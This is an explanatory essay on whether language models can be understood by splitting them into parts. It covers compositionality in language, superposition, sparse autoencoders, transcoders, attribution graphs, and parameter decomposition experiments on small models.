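# Compositional and Monolithic Representations of Language: Does Breaking Language Models into Small Parts Help?

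## What compositional and monolithic mean for a language model

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It computes each prediction using billions of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusted until the predictions were good. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what these numbers do. Researchers usually break the model into small parts and study them one at a time. This works only if the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

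Something is compositional if its meaning or behaviour follows from its parts and how they combine. It is monolithic if it works only as a whole, with no parts that anyone could understand separately. The idea of compositionality comes from the study of human language, where it is easiest to see.

### The principle of compositionality

The principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives it in its 2025 revision, is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. Someone who knows "Caesar", "conquered" and "Gaul", and knows how English puts a subject, a verb and an object together, needs nothing more to understand "Caesar conquered Gaul". The logician Richard Montague gave the idea a mathematical form in 1970. Write m(e) for the meaning of an expression e, and let F be a grammatical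 rule that joins k expressions into one. The language is compositional if every such F has a partner G, an operation on meanings, for which

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

The right-hand side contains only the meanings of the pieces, not the spelling of the words, the speaker's intentions or the earlier conversation.

The main argument for the principle is that people understand sentences they have never seen before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television". Readers who understand this sentence without being taught it must have worked out its meaning from things they had already learned. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks using the related observation that anyone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally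 understand "the dog is awake" too.

A compositional language can name the same objects with far fewer words. Suppose objects differ in colour, shape and size, with ten possible values for each attribute, so that there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 kinds of object. A speaker of a compositional language learns 30 words and the rule that a phrase giving size, colour and shape, in that order, refers to whatever has all three properties, while a speaker of a non-compositional language learns 1,000 separate names. With a fourth attribute, the first speaker needs 40 words and the second needs 10,000 names. In general, k attributes with n values each require n × k words in a compositional language and nᵏ names otherwise.

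Compositional names take fewer examples to learn, as well as less storage. A learner who knows the rule can learn all 30 words from ten well-chosen objects, since each object shows three values, and can then name the other 990. If every object has a separate name, a learner who knows 999 of them still can't work out the last one.

Even randomly assigned names can satisfy the formal definition, though. Suppose someone keeps the three-word names but assigns them at random, so that "large red cube" names a small green ball and "large red cone" names a medium blue ring. Each name still refers to exactly one kind of object, and no two words are synonyms, so the table with 1,000 rows is a function from words and word order to objects. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any language without synonyms or ambiguity is compositional in this weak sense. Theo Janssen proved a stronger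 result in 1983, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A theorist who may choose the grammatical rules freely can make practically any assignment of meanings compositional.

Calling a language compositional means little unless we limit what counts as a part and what counts as a rule for combining parts. The same is true of neural networks, because a researcher could reproduce any model with enough parts and a complicated enough rule. A decomposition is useful when its parts are few or simple, its rule is short, and together they give the right answer for combinations the researcher didn't use to find them.

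Real languages are not fully compositional, and idioms are the clearest exception. "Mary kicked the bucket" can mean that Mary died, but a listener can't work that out from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket". Replacing "bucket" with its synonym "pail" removes the idiomatic meaning. The linguist Ray Jackendoff put the number of English idioms at around 25,000. Speakers learn each one whole, much as they learn a long word, so idioms add to the vocabulary without changing the rules for combining words. Patterns like "laughed her head off" and "danced the night away" are harder to account for this way, because people may well understand new examples they were never taught.

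Context is a bigger problem for compositionality. Some context dependence is compatible with the principle. "I am Socrates" is true when Socrates says it and false when someone else does, but "I" follows a fixed rule (it refers to whoever is speaking), so context affects the sentence through the meaning of one of its parts. "Dog spoon" is harder to explain. At a children's party it may mean the spoon with a dog painted on it or the spoon the dogs have slobbered on, and in a gift shop it may mean the one commemorating a Chinese year of the dog. The word meanings and the grammar are the same in each case. Defenders of the principle reply that the phrase contains a silent element standing for the relation between dog and spoon, and whether such elements exist is an empirical question. Ambiguous words raise a further difficulty, because the rest of the sentence can determine which meaning a word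 has. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* gives the example "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", where the end of the sentence rules out the bird.

Chess notation shows that people can be fluent in a code that breaks the principle of compositionality. "Nb5" records that a knight moved to the square b5 but not where it came from, so the notation alone doesn't fully specify the move. Readers work out the starting square from the game so far, and they can do this for any number of games they have never seen. Fluency with new combinations is therefore evidence of compositional processing but doesn't prove it.

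### What is inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. Each layer adds new values to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

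A language model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. The model uses the weights to compute activations from each text, so the activations change with the text. The vectors and the outputs of the components inside each layer are activations.

Those components are attention heads and feed-forward neurons. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how strongly to draw on each of the others, then adds information from them in those proportions. A feed-forward neuron works on one token at a time. It multiplies each entry of the token's vector by a weight, sums the results, and passes the sum through a simple function that maps low values to roughly zero. The output, called the neuron's activation, sets how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds back to the token's vector. GPT-2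 XL has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Some of these components have functions that people can describe. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, collects examples from older models. In BERT, one attention head links possessive words to the nouns they belong with, such as "its" to "plant" in "its giant Renton, Walsh, plant". In RoBERTa, a neuron in the ninth layer responds to verbs in the simple past. In a translation system that predates today's designs, altering the activation of one neuron changed the French translation of "supported" from past to present tense.

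Components also work in groups. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One set of heads detects that "John" occurs twice. A second set uses that signal to suppress attention to "John" in a third set, which then copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Researchers call such a group of connected components a circuit.

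Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that both pictures contain a pointed, V-shaped contour and that the neuron detects this contour. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, answered that this way of counting meanings is too loose, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports. Whether a neuron has one meaning or two depends partly on how broad a concept the observer will accept.

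Superposition is a hypothesis about how polysemantic units arise. It assumes that each concept has a feature, a direction in the space of activations that represents it. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which the model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors together. According to the hypothesis, a model can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap only slightly. For example, three features could be arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two are active together, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identify the active features, but at half strength. The scheme works as long as few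 features are active at a time.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features can be at right angles to each other and still lie diagonally across two neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three such possibilities. This case has a simple remedy, which is to look along the features' directions instead of at single neurons.

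### The language, the representation and the explanation

A language, a model's internal representation of it, and a person's explanation of the model can each be compositional or monolithic. People often argue from one to another, but a conclusion about one may not hold for the others.

A network with 1,000 neurons could dedicate one neuron to each three-word name in the earlier example of 1,000 objects. It would answer every question about those objects correctly, but it would represent a compositional language as a list, with no part that represents red. This would be easy to detect, because the network would fail as soon as someone coined an eleventh colour word. Large language models do cope with new sentences, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is an open question whether they encode anything like a compositional semantics. If they don't, they are counterexamples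 to the argument that only compositional processing could explain the ability to handle new sentences.

A monolithic word can also have a compositional representation. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, the published version of the same paper, contrasts regular verbs such as "followed", where the ending marks the past, with irregular ones such as "went". No part of "went" means "past", so a speaker has to learn the word whole. A model may still represent it in two parts, one for going and one for the past tense. It does so if a past-tense neuron like the one in RoBERTa fires for "went" as it does for "followed".

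An explanation can just as easily fail to match the representation it describes. Someone might explain GPT-2's choice of "Mary" by saying that people don't usually hand drinks to themselves. This treats the model as a single block with some common sense, but its attention heads divide the work in a way a person can follow, without using common sense about drinks.

The opposite mistake, accepting an explanation in parts that doesn't match how the model works, is more tempting because such an explanation looks scientific. Consider a model that labels "good" and "not bad" as positive and "bad" and "not good" as negative. A person might explain it by giving each word a score and adding the scores up, with a total above zero meaning positive. No set of scores can produce all four labels. Since "good" is positive, "not" must have a negative score to make "not good" negative. But since "bad" is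 negative, "not" must have a positive score to make "not bad" positive. The phrases are still compositional, because "not" flips the label of whatever follows. The explanation uses the right parts but combines them with the wrong rule. Lipton (2016) warns more generally in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that explanations people produce after the fact often do not show how a model works, even when they are useful. An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's computation as well as its results.

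### Simulating a model and explaining its parts

What would it take for a person to understand a model properly? Lipton argued that the usual word for this, transparency, covers separate properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. (The remaining property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure: whether, for instance, one can prove that it settles on a unique solution. Modern neural networks lack it.)

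A medical decision tree shows how the properties differ. It might ask whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, then branch to another question. Each question makes sense by itself, so the tree is decomposable. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints. A doctor can follow one patient through it in 20 steps, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton concludes that simple parts don't guarantee transparency. A huge linear model or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Among later surveys, *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about large collections of simple rules, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees for the same reason.

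One of those surveys, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), goes further and treats any simulatable model as decomposable. That seems wrong on Lipton's strict definition. A person can work through a network with a dozen weights on paper in a few minutes and may still have no idea what any of the weights stands for. It is also possible to understand each part of a model without being able to simulate the whole model by hand.

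One weakness of decomposability is that the explanation of a part can depend on the parts around it. In a linear model that predicts flu, the sign of the weight on vaccination can flip depending on whether the model also includes age or immune deficiency, since the people most at risk may also be the most likely to get vaccinated. The weight seems easy to interpret on its own, but reading it that way can be misleading.

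People cannot simulate a language model by hand. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion weights, so at one multiplication per second a person would need almost half a century to predict a single token, and current models are far larger. Understanding them therefore depends on a demanding form of decomposability, in which each part has a meaning and the meanings combine into a prediction about the whole. Parts need meanings because knowing their arithmetic doesn't explain the model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* noted in 2023 that people know exactly what simple arithmetic each neuron performs, but don't know why it results in the behaviour they see.

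Researchers disagree about whether language models can be understood by breaking them into small parts. One view is that trained models already contain readable parts, which can be found among the neurons or with tools such as sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features. A second view is that ordinary training leaves models too tangled, so people should build them out of readable parts from the start. A third is that even a complete catalogue of explained parts would not amount to an understanding of the whole. The disagreement comes down to four questions that experiments can address: whether language models build the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words; whether different methods find the same parts in the same model; whether having the parts helps people predict, find and change what a model does; and whether compositional structure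 helps machines learn.

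## The case that trained models already contain separable parts

A language model's weights hold facts about French geography, Welsh grammar and Python conventions, and predicting the next word of a cake recipe requires almost none of them. The view that trained models already contain separable parts starts from this observation. If a model uses only some of its parts on each text, researchers should be able to identify which parts it uses on which texts and study them separately. *Paper Summary*, a 2026 post by the interpretability research company Goodfire, gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. On prompts that don't call for this fact, it should be possible to remove it from the weights without making the predictions worse.

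The arithmetic inside a model makes separable parts plausible. A neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to a token's vector. Weights that respond to one direction in activation space have no effect when the current vector is at right angles to it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network leaves some of its mechanisms unused, or less used, on any given input, and add that a network without this property could not be divided into functional units at all.

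Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also give a practical argument in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The space of a model's possible internal states grows exponentially with the model's size, and they see no way to search it unless it splits into independent components that people can understand one at a time. This explains why researchers want separable parts, but it isn't evidence that trained models contain them.

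### Nearly decomposable systems

The idea is older than language models. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts within each component interact strongly while the components interact weakly with each other. His example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature starts out uneven, the cubicles within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a few hours, and over several days the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures.

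In a language model, a feature's activation could play the role of the average temperature. It is a single number that later layers can use as a measure of how strongly a concept is present, regardless of which words put it there. If later layers respond only to a modest number of such summaries, a person can study what produces a summary separately from what uses it.

Nobody knows in advance where the divisions in a trained network lie, whereas Simon could see the walls of his building. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) therefore divides the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions, such as by predicting what an ablation will change. A poor decomposition undermines the later steps. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic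 citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Listing all four would not explain what the neuron contributes. Most work since 2022 has looked for parts other than neurons, although some researchers argued again in 2026 that neurons are good enough.

### How a network can hold more features than dimensions

Much of that work assumes superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network would do this by training very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew the features in advance. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a shorter list h, with m entries, and then recover them:

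h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures h along each of these directions. The list b contains adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared differences between x and x′ small, with more weight on the features that the researchers marked as important.

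When the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the m most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU did the same no matter how rare the features were. When the features were rare, the network with the ReLU stored extra features in overlapping directions. Five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions.

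A network can store two features in one dimension with few errors if each feature is rarely active. It can give them opposite directions, +1 and −1, so that a positive value means feature A is active and a negative value means feature B is. The scheme fails when both are active, because they cancel. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on 0.25% of inputs and exactly one is active on 9.5%. The network can therefore store twice as many features, but the scheme fails on about one in 39 of the inputs that contain at least one feature. If each feature were active half the time, it would fail on a third of those inputs.

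Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction vector and Ŵᵢ is that vector scaled to length 1. The sum in the denominator measures how far all the features, including feature i itself, extend along that direction. A feature that overlaps with no other has a share of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has a share of 1/2. Three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions form an equilateral triangle. Each overlaps with each of the other two by −1/2, so its share is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three shares add up to the two available dimensions.

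These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but the researchers built the data from separate, rare features, so the results don't establish that language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

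If a model's features overlap, looking at one neuron at a time will not reveal them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these features from the model's activations. They run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activation vectors from one layer. They train the autoencoder, a separate network, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

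The separate network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds the results:

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The matrix Wₑ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bₑ and b_d all come from training, which tries to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

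The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, which is zero when the decoder's output equals the original vector. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation. The researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Each direction has length 1 because otherwise training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

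The earlier example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, also shows what the penalty does. In coordinates, the directions are

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only the feature along d₂ is active, with strength 2, so the saved activation is x = (−1, 1.73). With the constants at zero, the encoder can measure x along each direction and set negative values to zero, as before, giving activations of 0, 2 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × d₂, which is exactly x.

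Activations of 1, 3 and 1 also rebuild x perfectly, as do 10, 12 and 10, because the three directions add up to zero and raising all three activations by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. Training for accuracy alone would not favour any of these answers over the others. The penalty is 2λ for activations of 0, 2 and 0 and 5λ for 1, 3 and 1, so training with the penalty favours the answer with one active feature.

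The penalty can also favour the wrong answer. Suppose the features along d₁ and d₂ are both active with strength 1, so x = (0.5, 0.87). The penalty for using both is 2λ. A larger dictionary could include a fourth direction that points straight at x, and the penalty for using that feature alone, with strength 1, would be only λ. If d₁ stood for "red" and d₂ for "cube", the penalty would push the autoencoder to learn a separate "red cube" feature, much like a language with a separate name for every object. Something similar happens in practice when dictionaries grow and broad features give way to several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. One of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained had over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

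Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method for finding sparse sums, although more powerful ones exist. Solving the problem exactly is too hard for a language model, so a stronger method might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model can't use. They also found no single score that showed whether an autoencoder had worked, so they relied on several signs, including the reconstruction error, how often each feature was active, and whether the features made sense to them.

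### The features of a one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment that made sparse autoencoders popular. They used a one-layer model with 512 neurons in its feed-forward part, and trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Of these features, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million texts, and another 292 were active so rarely that the researchers set them aside.

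One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This effect is an independent check, because the autoencoder was trained only on the model's activations, not its outputs. No single neuron is as specific to Arabic script. The neuron that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activity.

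Bricken and colleagues had picked this feature because it was easy to test. To find out how typical it was, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you see only the texts that activate them most, so he rated examples from intervals across the whole range, from weak activations to strong ones. He scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The gap is large, but all the ratings came from one member of the team, and weak activations fitted the explanations less well than strong ones.

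An automated test supported the same conclusion. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron, then used that explanation to judge whether the feature or neuron made a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The readable features seem to depend on what the model had learned, rather than merely describing patterns in English, Arabic and computer code that any network would pass along. To check this, the researchers shuffled the model's weights at random and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. It found features for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

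A readable dictionary can still miss some of the information the model uses. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the benefit that its feed-forward layer normally gives to its predictions. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The loss looked more serious in large models. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the resulting model predicted text about as well as GPT-4 would have after 10% of its training.

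### Linking features into circuits

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. To study that computation, researchers use transcoders, which have the same structure. A transcoder takes the vector that enters a feed-forward layer and is trained to predict the layer's output using a few features from a large dictionary. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers, so a single feature can represent something the model would otherwise pass along through many layers.

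Researchers can replace all of a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, run a prompt through this replacement model, and record the computation as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, and the possible next tokens. An arrow from one feature to another shows how much the source directly contributed to the target, calculated as the source's activation multiplied by how much the target would rise per unit of that activation. If the source has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the target, the arrow has a strength of 1.5. The arrow leaves out influence that passes through a third feature. Even a short prompt can produce a large graph, so researchers prune it to the nodes that matter most for the prediction.

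Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a collection of such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that make the name of a capital city more likely. Together, the two groups activate features that make "Austin" likely. To check this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. One would expect this result if the model combines a part for the state with a part for the question. The graph also contains a weaker, direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so combining these parts is not the whole computation.

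Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. Their method also took as given how much each attention head drew on each word, so a graph could show that information moved from one word to another without showing why.

### Splitting the weights

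Some researchers who believe that models contain separable parts think that features are the wrong kind of part. Activations are the inputs and outputs of a model's computations, and the weights carry out those computations. A transcoder imitates a layer with a wider network of a different form, so its features don't correspond to particular weights. This makes it hard to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour. It is also hard to predict whether the transcoder will still match the layer on texts unlike those it was trained on.

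Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, split up the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each term, or parameter component, is a rank-one matrix with a reading direction V_c and a writing direction U_c. (The paper calls each term a subcomponent and reserves "component" for groups of them.) The component takes the dot product of an input vector x with V_c and adds that multiple of U_c to the output. A matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A remainder term makes up any difference between the sum and the original matrix, and training keeps it small.

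There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and VPD looks for one in which the model needs as few components as possible on each text. A separate network uses the activations to assign every component a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A component with g = 1 must stay, while one with g = 0 can be removed, or weakened by any amount, without changing the model's prediction.

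The method then tests these labels by altering the weights. Each component gets a strength m_c somewhere between its importance g_c and 1, and the altered matrix is

W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ.

An important component keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength from 0 to 1. The altered model should give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original. Training penalises the difference between the two sets of probabilities and the total importance, so that components count as important only when they are necessary for the prediction. A further penalty on components that are important very often discourages combining two unrelated jobs in one component.

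Switching off all the supposedly unimportant components at once and checking whether the output stays the same can miss components that cancel each other out. Suppose that one component raises the score of the word "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the prediction, so the test would wrongly label both as unused.

The simple test would also accept a decomposition that explains nothing. A researcher could invent one component for each training text, choose its numbers so that it produces the right output on that text, and label it unimportant on every other text. With the unimportant components switched off, this decomposition would reproduce every prediction, but it would only be a lookup table. It fails when the test requires the output to stay the same with any combination of the unimportant components switched back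 on, because those components interfere with the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also hope that this requirement will let explanations be combined. If one set of components explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should still work on both.

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of components. VPD uses random strengths to test typical combinations and an adversarial search to look for the worst ones. The search adjusts the strengths of the unimportant components step by step, in the direction that most damages the prediction. The earlier version of the method used only random strengths.

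### The parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million weights that they had trained on ordinary text. They split 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 components and used 9,972. On average, 205 were important at each token, about 2% of those in use. The argument for separable parts predicts this pattern, though VPD's training favored small numbers of components.

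A better sign is that the number of components in use barely changed with the number the researchers allowed. They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available components. By a somewhat different count, which includes only components active at least once in a million tokens, each run used between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders for the same model used nearly all their available features, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. A transcoder's feature count therefore reflects the size the researcher chose, while VPD's count seems to reflect something about the model. However, similar counts don't guarantee that the runs found the same parts.

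Many of the components have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one component is important on nearly every token and directs attention to the tokens just before the current one. Ablating it sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it, while ablating any other component of the same kind made no visible difference. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of this behaviour.

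Components also combine in attention. The attention from one token to an earlier one depends on a score, which sums one term for each pair of components, where one acts on the current token and the other on the earlier token. For example, one component responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and another responds to "it". Together they connect the verb to the pronoun in phrases like "it is" and "it seems", though they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

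The researchers also traced predictions through the whole model. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". They searched for a small set of components that would produce this word with everything else switched off, and found a set of six. Four carry a signal associated with women from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, so they appear to explain the prediction completely.

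The six-component circuit fails the adversarial test. When the search could restore other components at harmful strengths, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six components are enough to produce the word, but they don't suppress other parts of the model that would predict different words. When the researchers also trained for adversarial ablation, they found a set of 150 components, and even with all of them in place the search lowered the probability to 0.443. The corresponding set for "The prince lost his" had 160 components, 95 of which also appear in the princess set at the same positions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, because the researchers who found them didn't use adversarial tests.

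If the components are real parts of the model, changing one should change the behaviour it controls. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They left its reading direction alone and replaced its writing direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without further training. They also made the same change by fine-tuning a small add-on to the same weight matrix. With 947 training examples, fine-tuning produced the surprised faces with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only 10, it had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to emoticons.

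### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The central claim is that a model needs only a few of its parts on each text. The most direct test is to keep only those parts and see how well the model still predicts, usually measured by prediction loss (lower is better). Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in quality, because the last improvements take most of the training. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also report the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

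| Components left on | Prediction loss | Share of training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important components, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The sum of all the components is close to the original model. The loss occurs when the method selects the components each text needs. When the other components are removed or weakened, the model performs like a version that stopped between 8% and 27% of the way through training. That compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, especially since the GPT-4 experiment replaced only one layer, but the two models are too different for the comparison to mean much. The short explanations leave out most of what the small model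 learned later in training.

When the researchers replaced all the feed-forward layers, VPD also gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained both methods toward the same goal, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, although it did better when the test differed from the training goal.

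The adversarial results are more worrying, because a long enough search can wreck the model by changing only components that the method had labelled as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the altered model's predictions moved from the original's using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the divergence was 0.83, and the model still wrote text that was not entirely nonsense. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Setting every weight matrix in the model to zero gives about 67.

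Whether this refutes the labels depends on how strict the test should be. Bushnaq and colleagues note that even a correct decomposition could fail an unlimited search, because unused parts still produce a little noise, and an adversary can make the noise from thousands of them add up until it changes the output. They propose that a decomposition is good enough if it survives the ablations people would want to make. This standard is reasonable for editing emoticons, but less reassuring for combining explanations of many texts into an explanation of the whole model. The researchers say they don't know how much robustness that would take.

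Goodfire is more confident in its summary, where it says that components are real computational structure if they add up to the original weights, are simple, are rarely needed, and still behave like the original model. The small model's components clearly meet the first two conditions. They are rarely needed only if one accepts the labels, which the adversarial search overturned.

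## The case for building models out of readable parts

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition to search for readable parts in models trained only to make good predictions. Some argue that training itself should produce readable parts, so that nobody has to look for them afterwards.

### Rudin's argument against explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), writing about the software that courts and hospitals use to make decisions. An explanation of such software is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argued that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched perfectly, people could use it instead of the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time misrepresents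 it the other 10%, and its users can't tell when.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can give similar scores to one that doesn't. Rudin thought it entirely possible that COMPAS did not depend on race beyond these correlations.

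Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to read. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, whereas the CORELS algorithm learned a short list of rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin therefore called the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, mainly for data whose columns are already meaningful, such as age and number of arrests.

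That claim doesn't transfer easily to language models. A token's vector has no labeled columns such as age, and nobody has written a short list of rules that produces fluent English, so only experiments can show how much readable structure hurts performance. Rudin's claim about faithfulness transfers better, but it is too strong as stated, because a rewritten model can match the original exactly and still be easier to read. Parameter decomposition aims to produce such a rewrite.

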